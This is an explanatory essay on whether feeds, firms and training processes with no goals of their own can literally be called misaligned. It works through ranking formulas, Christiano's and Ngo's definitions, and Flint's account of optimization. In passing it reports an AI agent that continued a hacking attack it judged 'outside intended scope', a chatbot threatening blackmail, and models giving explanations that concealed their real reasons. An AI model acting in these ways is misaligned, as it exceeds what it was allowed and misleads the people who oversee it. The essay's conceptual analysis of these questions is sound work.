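# Calling recommender systems and other agentless optimization processes misaligned

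## What people mean when they call a feed, a firm or a training process misaligned

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a system is misaligned when what it does or aims at doesn't fit what some person or group wants from it. The best-known worry is about an AI system with goals of its own that conflict with human ones. But people also use the word for things that have no obvious goals. They call a social media feed misaligned with its users, a company misaligned with the public, and a training procedure misaligned with the intentions of the engineers who set it up. Each of these pushes up some number, such as clicks, sales or a test score, and can do damage in the process. It is much less clear that any of them has goals, so it is hard to know what "misaligned" means in these cases and whether it is literally true.

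### The word in use

Most of the examples concern recommender systems, which are software that picks and orders items for a user out of a large stock, as the YouTube homepage and the Facebook feed do. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon (2019) tried to interest effective altruists, who look for the causes where money and work do the most good, in such software. By aligning recommender systems they mean any work that leads widely used ones "to align better with user values". This definition uses the word it defines, but their examples make it clearer. A better aligned system would optimize more for what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. It would also take less effort to supervise and would less often show people traumatizing or highly manipulative material. They think the large platforms fall short because the platforms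 optimize for numbers that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, but that correlate only weakly with what users care about. The definition doesn't require the software to have a goal or to be proven harmful. In 2021 the two added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was weak, but they didn't change the definition.

An engineer on Netflix's recommender replied under the essay, "I genuinely don't know what this means." The engineer wrote that people would surely take Netflix's suggestions over random ones, so in a basic sense the system was already aligned. And since Netflix earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing, it could be misaligned with what people want only if their own spending was too. Another commenter objected that YouTube's recommendations kept them on the site longer than they wanted, and proposed a minimal standard under which a system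 is aligned if the user is better off because the recommendations exist. These tests differ because a feed could easily beat random selection and still leave its users worse off than no feed at all.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses stronger language. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) credits him with the claim that social media AI is already misaligned with humanity. In his BBC Reith Lectures, quoted in Computing's *Social media*, Russell said that the algorithm acts "like any rational entity" by learning to alter its environment, in this case the user's mind, to get more reward for itself. The article explains that a feed that has to hold people's attention does better when their behavior is easy to predict, so it benefits from making them more predictable. This account treats the misaligned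 algorithm as an entity with its own reward. News reports often use similar language. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described a Berkeley study in which Russell took part as showing that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" users' preferences, beliefs and mood.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, borrow the term "principal" from economics, where it means the party on whose behalf another acts. They describe the value alignment problem as making an AI system's behavior fit its principal's values. For recommenders, they name several principals: users, system designers and society as a whole. Clickbait is one of their earliest cases of "recommender misalignment". Early systems showed people the items they were most likely to click on, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles whatever the quality of the content. Designers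 treated this as a measurement problem. They began measuring other things, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before returning to the list, and later trained software on examples of clickbait that people had labeled.

A recent use treats misalignment as a measurable distance between a user's values and those expressed in a feed's posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 users and scored each on a standard list of 19 personal values. They then used the same list to score posts in each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user has chosen, and "For You" feed, which the algorithm fills. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts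 that matched them. A feed can be misaligned in this sense without having aims, although the article's headline describes the algorithm as disagreeing with the user. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a remedy based on the same theory of values, in which users set weights on the values they want to see and the software ranks posts accordingly.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to organizations. It argues that an AI system can fit its operator's intentions perfectly and still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals are misaligned with those of other institutions and individuals. It traces how a user's desire for meaningful connection turns into engagement metrics in the recommender, then into daily active users at the company and quarterly revenue in the market. AI safety researchers also apply the word to training.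 They speak of outer misalignment when the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training), reward or feedback favors something different from what developers want.

Some definitions of misalignment would exclude some of these uses. Kierans and colleagues measure misalignment in a population as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals. They stipulate that an agent with no goal in a given area conflicts with no one in that area. Under this definition, a feed can be misaligned with someone only if it has a goal, so when they apply their model to a shopping recommender, they have to count the recommender as an agent.

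### How an engagement ranker works

Engagement is measured user activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) explains why platforms rely on it. Software can use engagement to decide which post to show one person at one moment, because every post in the feed produces feedback about whether and how the user reacted. A company may care about advertising revenue, returning customers or even civic life, but these don't help the software make that decision.

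X has published much of its own procedure, so it is possible to follow one ranker from start to finish. As X (2026) describes it, the software first gathers candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the rest of the network. It drops duplicates, old posts and posts by authors the user has blocked. A machine-learning model then looks at what the user has liked, answered and shared before, and estimates for each remaining post the probability of fifteen actions. They range from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. Narayanan boils the logic of such estimates down to one question: how did similar users engage with similar posts? The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

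score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

It makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

The weights determine which actions count and how much. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports the weights that the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson took from the source code of the version X released in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, around 5 for a reply and around 20 for copying the post's link. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), also lists negative weights, including −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than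 a like. X added a note to the code to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The company also keeps changing these weights. By December, according to the commentator Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. Narayanan had noticed this when Twitter first published its formula (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). The company stored the weights separately from the code because it needed to adjust them so often.

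To see what can go wrong, suppose a ranker orders two posts by predicting only clicks and comments, with a weight of 1 for a click and 5 for a comment.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score | User's later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80 | 2 out of 10 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 8 out of 10 |

The ranker puts A first. Later the user looks back and rates A 2 and B 8. Perhaps A insulted the user's home town, which is why the user was likely to comment on it. The chances in this example are unrealistically high, since Narayanan reports that on most platforms users engage with less than 1% of recommended posts.

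Changing the two weights cannot fix this, because post A is more likely than post B to get a click and also more likely to get a comment, so any pair of positive weights puts A first. The order changes only if the ranker considers something else. Suppose it also predicted "not interested" reactions, with a weight of −40, and gave A a 1% chance of one and B no chance. A would lose 0.40 points and end up at 0.40, just behind B.

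### Where anything wants something

In this procedure, the user and the people who choose the weights have wants, but the formula contains only the weights. The user's wants conflict, because she feels an urge to answer post A now but on reflection would prefer to have seen B. Facebook's staff had an intention when they introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Their stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. As Narayanan recounts, the formula gave resharing a post 30 times the weight of liking it. Divisive posts gained reach, the opposite of what the company intended, and in 2020 it cut the weight for reshares to 1.5.

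The software itself is harder to describe. Its predictive model produces the figure 0.30, and its sorting step puts larger numbers before smaller ones. It does not use the ratings of 2 and 8, because it never receives them. But the ranker does estimate what the user will do after seeing a post and shows the posts with the highest estimates, which resembles part of what an agent does. An agent, in the sense that matters here, represents outcomes, prefers some of them, and selects actions because of what it expects them to bring about, as a person does when picking a restaurant for its food. A ranker's predictions may well count as representing outcomes, but it is disputable whether sorting by a weighted sum counts as preferring any of them.

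There is less dispute that a feed belongs to an optimization process, meaning any process that reliably pushes the world toward states that score higher on some measure, whether or not anything in it has goals. The process contains many agents if one counts the people who run it, though the ranker alone may contain none. When Vendrov and Nixon call the effort behind the big feeds one of the world's most powerful optimization processes, they include thousands of engineers along with the machine learning and computing power. These engineers test changes on randomly chosen users and measure the effect on metrics. In early 2021, for example, Facebook built a model to demote posts like those users had called "bad for the world". The model worked, but users opened the app less often, and Narayanan reports that the company deployed a weaker version instead. The people who made that decision could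 have stated their reasons.

### Objective, proxy and target

Three further terms describe the two-post example without settling that question. The objective is the quantity that a process is built or selected to increase. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that some set of metrics defines the objective in most AI systems. The target is the interests, wishes or values against which someone judges the process. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target. The ranker's objective is the weighted score. If the target is the user's considered view, the later ratings are a rough record of it, and the weighted score is a proxy for it as well as the objective. How good a proxy the score is depends on the target, since the same score might be a poor proxy for what the user values and a good one for what the company earns.

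The terms also apply to a firm that works to a quota. Suppose a city pays a contractor for every pothole it fills. The objective is the number of filled holes, and the target is a road network that residents can drive on safely. The contractor can do very well by filling four hundred shallow holes and leaving the twenty deep ones, which take a day each. This process certainly includes agents, since the foreman who drives past a deep hole knows what the firm gets paid for and acts on it. Whether the firm itself is also an agent is a separate question.

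A model in training is closer to the ranker. When a developer trains a chatbot, the model produces answers over many rounds, human raters score them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is the raters' score, and the target is accurate and useful answers. If raters in a hurry give high marks to confident answers, training will make the model sound more confident, whether or not it is right. The training procedure is arithmetic, much like the weighted sum in the feed. The finished model may or may not have goals of its own, but it is distinct from the process that shaped it, so a claim about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

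Each case involves what can be called an objective mismatch, meaning that the objective differs enough from the target that increasing the objective damages or neglects the target. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it to guide decisions, describes one way such a mismatch arises.

### Four readings

People can accept everything so far, including every number in the table, and still disagree about whether the ranker is misaligned, because the word has four main meanings.

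On the agent reading, only something with goals can be misaligned, because misalignment is a conflict between one party's goals and what another party wants or values. The ranker that put post A above post B can therefore be misaligned only if it has a goal, though the people who built it and chose its weights may be misaligned.

On the process reading, "misaligned" literally describes any optimization process that pushes the world away from the target. Because the ranker reliably favors posts like A over posts like B, it is misaligned with the user whether or not anything inside it wants clicks.

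On the mismatch reading, the gap between objective and target is a real defect, but it is separate from having the wrong goals and has its own causes and remedies. In the example, the weighted score and the user's ratings rank the two posts in opposite orders, and "objective mismatch" describes that accurately.

On the metaphor reading, people who call the ranker misaligned are talking about it as if it wanted something, much as a driver might say that an old car refuses to start. The literal facts in the example are the scores, the ratings and the decisions of the people who set the weights. The word "misaligned" adds a comparison with a badly motivated agent, which may or may not be helpful.

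## The view that only something with goals can be misaligned

The best-known source of the agent reading is a definition that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published in 2018. Under this definition, an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition is motivational because it classifies systems by what they are trying to do, whereas an outcome-based definition would use what they do or bring about.

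Christiano explains the idea with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help a person, H. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or fail to see that an errand will have a bad side effect, and still be aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned. Suppose the assistant buys apples, thinking that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behavior because the assistant was trying to get H what H wants. Under an outcome-based definition, it could easily count as misaligned, since H ends up with the wrong fruit.

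The definition stops applying at very low levels of ability. Christiano wrote that it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned with H if the assistant can't recognize or communicate with H. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the example of software that recognizes digits, which people find useful even though it makes little sense to ask whether it is "trying" to help them.

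Christiano thinks it is a mistake to extend the definition to every machine-learning system by assuming that a system tries to do whatever its designers optimized it for. Natural selection optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. By the same reasoning, engineers building a feed to raise engagement doesn't mean the feed is trying to raise engagement.

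### What a recommender lacks

Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommender systems might also help with the alignment of AI in general. In 2021, Shah wrote that he expected little help of this kind. He thought the core feature of alignment is that the AI system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations nobody has seen before, which in his view recommender systems don't do.

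New posts enter a feed every minute, so Shah can't mean novelty alone. Someone determined to keep a friend at a party can improvise, for instance by hiding the friend's coat or canceling the taxi. The ranker in the two-post example can only give a post a place in the list, however unfamiliar the post is.

Shah's brief remark about which research carries over to which problem leaves open what it means to have a goal. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed an answer in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). He defines the goals of a policy, the trained part of a system that chooses its actions, as internal representations of features of outcomes. These representations are stored in the neural network's weights and correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how good different outcomes are. A goal is final if this correlation remains after controlling for other features, so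 that the policy values it for its own sake. Ngo calls a policy misaligned when it has learned final goals that correlate poorly with human preferences.

Ngo's example of such representations is from a program DeepMind trained to play a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III. Researchers found one neuron that activates when the program's own flag is taken and another that does so when a teammate holds a flag. Nobody knows exactly how these neurons influence the program's play, but Ngo thinks it would be very strange if the network didn't somehow represent which of these events is better.

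The definition implies that a policy that has learned no goals is "neither aligned nor misaligned". Similarly, a pocket calculator is neither honest nor dishonest, even when a faulty key makes it show the wrong sum.

Some definitions that mention goals still allow something without goals to be misaligned. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) compares several definitions. Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned if it is unintended and results specifically from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model aligned if it pursues goals, has values or optimizes an objective function that matches what people want it to have, and misaligned otherwise. Taken literally, Dung's wording makes a model with no goals, values or objective function misaligned, because it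 doesn't pursue the right thing. His definition may also cover the ranker, because it mentions objective functions.

In a later essay, Ngo argued that alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AIs, and that using the same words to classify research projects causes problems. For example, training a language model on human feedback makes it both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently, so the effects of this training don't determine whether it is alignment or capabilities research.

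### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Whether X is aligned or misaligned with H depends on whether what X is trying to do fits what H wants.
2. X is trying to do something only if X has goals, meaning that it represents outcomes, favors some of them and acts as it does because of that.
3. So only something with goals can be aligned or misaligned.
4. An engagement ranker has no goals in this sense.
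5. So an engagement ranker is neither aligned nor misaligned with its users.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the definition in step 1, the account of trying in step 2 or the claim about rankers in step 4. The definition is partly a choice. Christiano wrote that a broader one would also be defensible, and he had no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment", as long as there was some term for the one he described. Ngo admits that his goal-based definition is less precise than a behavior-based one in the same essay, and he encourages researchers to switch between them. So neither of them gives people who call feeds misaligned much reason to think they are misusing the word, and anyone defending the restriction has to argue that it is useful.

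### What the restriction protects

One benefit of this view is that it separates bad motives from incompetence, which often needs a different remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes a trained system that becomes incompetent in new surroundings from one that competently pursues the wrong goal there. It describes an experiment in which a program was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. There were more boxes than keys during training but more keys than boxes in the test, and the program kept skillfully collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

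The difference matters, for example, in a program that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted results. If the program fails because its predictions are poor, better predictions will help, but if the scoring is biased, they can make things worse because the program then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Developers who treat both problems simply as failures won't know whether better predictions will help or do damage.

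Knowing a system's motives also helps people predict what it will do in new situations. The assistant who bought apples by mistake will buy oranges after learning that H prefers them. An assistant who bought apples because a cousin runs the apple stall will serve H well only as long as H's wishes happen to suit the cousin. A single bag of apples doesn't reveal the difference. Worries about advanced AI depend heavily on such predictions. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that arguments for catastrophic risk often start from the idea that agents pursue goals, since agents with very different final goals may all have an incentive to preserve themselves or seek power. Thorstad replies that many experimental examples of systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple programs, and that none comes close to the kind of failure that a catastrophe would require.

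Restricting misalignment to systems with goals also keeps it separate from harm. Thorstad points out that a system which valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, though hardly dangerous. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome can't by itself establish that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If people treat bad results as proof of misalignment, the word could become a catch-all explanation for failure. But Großmann proposes judging a system against intentions or other targets that people have fixed in advance, and a system without goals can miss such a target too. His argument therefore counts against judging by outcomes alone, but doesn't show that misalignment requires goals.

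Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar division. It uses "misalignment" for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, the paper calls this a mistake. It uses "structural risks" for harm that comes from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

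### The verdict on the two posts

Suppose three people do the ranker's job by hand. They all put post A, which insults the user's home town, above post B. Nora does it because she believes the user enjoys a good argument. Felix does it because he earns a bonus for every comment, though he knows the user will regret reading A. Ruth, a temp, doesn't read the posts. She multiplies the chances by the weights on a sheet and sorts the totals.

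By Christiano's definition, Nora is aligned with the user but bad at the job, while Felix is misaligned. Ruth has goals of her own, but they don't affect the order of the posts.

Now suppose someone shows all three the user's later ratings, 2 for A and 8 for B. Nora moves B to the top. Felix leaves A where it is, and if the company removes the comment button, he will look for another way to earn his bonus. Ruth carries on as before because her sheet has no line for ratings. If her manager gave her a new sheet that ranked posts by predicted ratings, she would put B first without resisting the change.

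The ranker is most like Ruth. It would produce the same order even if the ratings were stored in a nearby database, and it would do nothing to stop an engineer from changing the formula. On the motivational view, it is therefore not misaligned with the user, though the people who decided to reward comments may be. Christiano also allows that a group can count as trying to do one thing, for example when its members reach an efficient compromise and act on it coherently. A less coherent group may be trying to do many things at once, and he thinks the idea of a single motive may not apply to it.

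This verdict is less comfortable because correcting a prediction can be what puts A first. Suppose an older version of the ranker put the chance that the user would comment on A at 0.02 instead of 0.10. A would then score 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, below B's 0.45, so the user would see B first. After engineers correct the prediction, A scores 0.80 and goes to the top. The ranker is now more accurate, and the user gets the post that she will rate 2.

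Ngo and colleagues use this pattern to explain why a wrong goal differs from a lack of competence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) draws a similar line between harms from misdirected competence and harms from incompetence. Yet Ruth could produce the same pattern with more accurate probabilities, without caring about comments. So people can distinguish a system that needs better predictions from one that gets worse with better predictions, even when neither has goals. Goals still matter for predicting how Felix responds to the missing comment button.

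Whether the ranker has goals also depends on what counts as a goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say that a policy plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to a favored set of outcomes. On a loose reading, this includes the ranker, which selects posts by predicting whether they will lead to clicks and comments.

Their main example is a program called PlaNet, which predicts where many possible sequences of actions would lead, estimates the total reward along each, and uses these estimates to refine its plan. The ranker has rough counterparts to the predictions and rewards, but it predicts only one step ahead, and its weights were chosen by people. Researchers disagree about whether any recommenders in use plan further ahead. The definition in *Outer vs inner misalignment* excludes the simple ranker more clearly,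 because it requires goals that the policy has learned and stores in its own network.

### Verdicts that depend on a system's internals

A common objection to the motivational view is that it makes people wait for answers to hard questions about what goes on inside a system. Ngo wrote in 2022 that nobody knew whether GPT-3, an early large language model, internally estimated the value of different conversational outcomes. He hoped interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, would settle the question. Thorstad notes that even current systems are hard to interpret, and that a system with misaligned goals may have reason to hide them. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith sets out a plan for shaping the motivations of AI systems, and he expects that success will require significant scientific progress.

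For the two-post ranker this is only a small problem, since anyone who has the formula can see how it works. It is a bigger problem for large networks, but people often have to judge motives from incomplete evidence, and the evidence is sometimes quite direct. Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organization METR into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. One of the AI agents wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that they should continue, because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. Such written reasons can mislead, though. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe a study in which language models relied on an irrelevant pattern, such as the correct answer always having been "A", and then gave plausible explanations that didn't mention it.

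Under outcome-based definitions, it can take even longer to determine whether a system is misaligned. Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, people might reasonably have considered the system aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system could become misaligned under a definition based only on consequences, decades after the invention. It is also unclear when that judgment would be final.

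Another response is to require less of a system's internal workings before calling it misaligned. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. On their more precise definition, a system's behavior is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse, meaning factors in the system or its training process that the system could in principle predict. Their examples include lending software that disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups because part of the model changes its evaluation according to their protected status. But they count it as only a mistake if a system jokes about death with someone at a funeral when nobody has told it about the funeral.

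This broader sense makes the definition easier to apply, but it also means a system can count as misaligned without trying to do anything. The ranker puts the insulting post first because of its own predictions and weights. If its designers wouldn't endorse ranking posts for that reason, and the post does harm, the ranker could well count as misaligned. So Shah, who had set recommenders apart from alignment in 2021, later helped write a definition that may cover some of them.

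### Harms that seem to lose their name

The other main objection is that the view leaves large harms without a name. A feed could make millions of people worse off, and the feed's defenders could reply that it isn't misaligned because it has no goals. Experts disagree about how much goals matter here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant commented that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model" and not from the AI's own goals. Another called this an inflexibly anthropomorphic way to think about agency, and wrote that a model may be aligned with its user but not with society, and that even a mere simulator of language could take harmful actions that no human intended.

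Defenders of the motivational view can answer that people already have words for these harms. The two-post ranker is harmful if it leaves the user worse off, and it is badly specified if its formula leaves out something it should include. Both descriptions are literal, and the second directs attention to the formula, which engineers can change. Someone can also deny that a feed is misaligned and still think it matters. Shah was unconvinced by the evidence that recommenders do serious harm, but he still thought people could reasonably want to work on them because of their huge scale.

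Jha and colleagues suggest another way to keep the distinction. They advise researchers to use qualified terms, such as "preference alignment" for systems that have something like preferences. A label like that could name the motivational sense without restricting the word "alignment" to it.

The choice of definition can affect research priorities, however. In the discussion of Christiano's definition, one commenter worried that it moved important problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI, out of "alignment" and implied that they mattered less. Christiano agreed that definitions shouldn't be used to implicitly lower the priority of research, and regretted writing that the problems he left out were less urgent. Shah and colleagues likewise leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan, but they give separate reasons. They expect ordinary safety engineering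 to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily provide.

The user who keeps seeing posts like A may be objecting that the feed systematically works against her and gets better at this as its predictions improve. Another problem with the substitute words "harmful" and "badly specified" is that they don't express this objection. "Harmful" applies equally to a chair that collapses once. "Badly specified" suggests that the people who wrote the formula wanted something else, but a company that wanted comments and got them may be satisfied with its formula. Jha and colleagues point out that a recommender can do just what its developers intend and still contribute to addiction or polarization.

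## The view that any optimization process can literally be misaligned

People who hold the process reading think "misaligned" already applies to anything that reliably works against a user, whether or not it intends to. They take the word to describe a relation between a process and a target. Agents are, in their view, only one kind of process, so a feed can be misaligned as literally as a person can.

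### Wheels, teeth and protesters

English speakers called things misaligned long before anyone worried about AI. Merriam-Webster defines *misalignment* as being "out of correct position or improperly adjusted", dates the noun to 1870 and gives examples involving body parts and worn typewriters. It dates the verb *misalign* to 1908, and its examples include train wheels, rails and eyes.

Teeth, wheels and recommender feeds don't have goals. A dentist who calls teeth misaligned is comparing where they are with where they ought to be, and a mechanic does the same with wheels. A feed is more like wheels than teeth because it has a steady effect. Misaligned wheels make a car drift to one side, and the driver has to keep correcting it.

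The verb "align" also has a sense that involves goals. Merriam-Webster's *align* entry covers both putting books in line on a shelf and siding with protesters, and only someone who can take sides can do the latter. "Aligned with the user" might therefore mean that a feed fits her, as a wheel fits a car, or that it is on her side. Wiktionary's *alignment* entry has a separate AI sense, which concerns the goals and values of an artificial intelligence, but Merriam-Webster's still had none in November 2026.

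A person can call a feed with no goals misaligned without misusing English. But dictionary definitions don't determine what AI researchers mean by the word, because a field can give an ordinary word a narrower meaning, as physicists did with "work". The ordinary sense also has nothing to do with optimization, since it applies to crooked teeth, which don't optimize anything.

### Definitions that look at results

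Some definitions from AI research seem broad enough for the process reading. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an online reference article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), describes alignment as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Christiano's assistant, who brings H apples instead of oranges, doesn't meet this standard. Yudkowsky says the word should suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as people have to point a rocket. The comparison suits the process reading because a rocket can be off course without wanting anything. However, the article defines a field of research on "advanced agents", not a property that any process might have or lack.

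Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety discussions, cited this article when he argued with Christiano about which usage came first. Dai thought the broad sense did, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had switched to "alignment" from "Friendly AI", apparently as an exact synonym, and "Friendly AI" included the problem of finding out what people's values are. Christiano replied that MIRI had introduced "aligned" for a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered basically his own meaning. He added that the Arbital article came well after much other usage, and that Yudkowsky had applied "misaligned" in a talk to a robot's utility function, the formula for how much it values each outcome.

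Dai thought even MIRI's phrase suggested judging alignment by results, because most people would say that an assistant who brings home the oranges pursues H's good more *reliably*. He wanted to keep "AI alignment" for the broad problem and call the narrow one "AI motivation". Christiano objected that when people split a term in two, the part that covers most of the existing usage should keep the old name.

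The dates are inconclusive. Yudkowsky first dated the article March 2015, before Christiano adopted his usage in 2017, but revised it until January 2017, so he may have added the broad wording after the first version. Either answer would give little support to people who call feeds misaligned, because Dai and Christiano were both discussing advanced AI systems that pursue goals, even though they disagreed about which problems the word covers.

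The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which ASIS International says is supported by more than 30 nations and international organizations, goes further. It calls an AI system misaligned if it has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours" that conflict with people's intentions. Those people may be developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The report counts an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user as misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such outputs. CSIS's policy primer *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also begins its definition with a system's behavior, and cautions that worrying test results don't mean today's models have malicious objectives.

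Under the behavioral wording, the two-post ranker could well be misaligned. The report's glossary gives ranking web search results as an example of narrow AI, so a feed's ranker should count as AI too. It also has a steady tendency to put A above B. But a box in the same chapter describes a model as misaligned when it "acquires goals" that conflict with its developers' intentions, and a ranker without goals wouldn't meet that description. The report uses both wordings without saying which takes precedence, so both sides can cite it.

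### Optimization without an optimizer

The process reading needs a way to tell which goalless things are optimizing at all. Alex Flint offers one in *The ground of optimization*. Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by reference to an agent: part of the world ends up in a state that ranks high in the agent's preferences and was unlikely to arise by itself. Flint's definition leaves out the agent. An optimizing system is one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. (Flint's target states are simply where the system ends up, which may be far from what anyone wants.)

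A short program that computes the square root of two is a simple example of an optimization process. It starts with a guess x and adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x slightly downhill. If x is 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. The guesses gradually rise to about 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 1.9 while the program is running, the slope becomes positive and the guesses fall back to the same answer. Only a limited range of guesses, called the basin of attraction, leads to this answer. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414 instead.

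A ball in a valley also passes Flint's test, since it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. Billiard balls fail because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap fails too, because it keeps water in but doesn't bring spilled water back. A tree passes easily, because it grows back toward its full size even after people cut off its branches or fell it at the base. Flint doesn't think it makes sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimizing and which part undergoes it.

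Optimizing systems also differ in how easily someone can redirect them. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different room, while no tiny change will make a ball settle halfway up a hill. They differ, too, in how much disturbance they can withstand. If a robot is looking after the ball, the ball will reach the bottom of the valley even if someone builds a barrier, because the robot can lift it over. Flint treats this difference as a matter of degree, so the ball alone is a weak optimizing system and the ball with the robot is a stronger one.

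Flint's definition is not the only possible one. *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that researchers have no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and tend to feel they know one when they see it. Flint's test also fits some cases poorly. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving one equation is clearly optimizing, but it doesn't make a series of guesses that someone could disturb.

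### A feed that retrains every night

Suppose the company behind the two-post ranker retrains its predictive model every night on the day's clicks and comments. The weights stay at 1 for a click and 5 for a comment.

Sorting alone passes Flint's test in a small way. Ten posts can start in any of 3,628,800 orders, and sorting them by score always produces the same order if no two scores are equal. If someone drags B above A on the screen, the next refresh puts A back above B. But the target state is only a list sorted by score, whatever the scores are.

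Retraining makes the system much more robust. Suppose a fault resets the estimated chance of a comment on A from 0.10 to the older ranker's 0.02, so that B goes first again. Users who see posts like A still comment on them 10% of the time. If each night's training closes half the gap between the estimate and this rate, the estimate rises to 0.06 after one night and 0.08 after two. A's score rises to 0.60 and then 0.70, against B's 0.45, so A is back on top by the first morning even if no employee has noticed the fault.

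This basin also has an edge, because a real feed chooses from far more posts than anyone will see. If the fault made the estimate so low that posts like A disappeared from everyone's screen, the company would collect no new comments on them, and the error might last until the company showed some of them at random.

Suppose an engineer changes the weight for a comment from 5 to −5. A scores 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 and B scores 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so B goes first. Retraining won't undo this, because it adjusts only the predictions. The feed now moves just as steadily toward posts people won't comment on. In Flint's terms, the feed is easy to redirect, more like the robot than the ball.

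If the system also includes the staff, it may resist even this change. When engagement fell, Facebook's staff weakened the model that demoted posts "bad for the world". If staff reverse any change that lowers engagement, the whole company becomes an optimizing system for engagement. That system contains agents, but the nightly retraining alone keeps bringing A back as long as the weights reward comments. This gives the process reading a real example of something that works against the user without anyone deciding that it should.

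Flint's account fits ordinary complaints about feeds less well in another respect, because his systems include whatever the process acts on. This one therefore includes the user, whose own comments help return A to the top. He would also reject the question of whether the ranker is "the optimizer", just as he rejects the question of whether a person's liver is an optimizer for making money. The person couldn't earn anything without a liver, but only the whole system tends toward making money. On his account, the combination of feed, users and training tends toward a state the user will rate 2 out of 10.

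### Seven collisions and a county road

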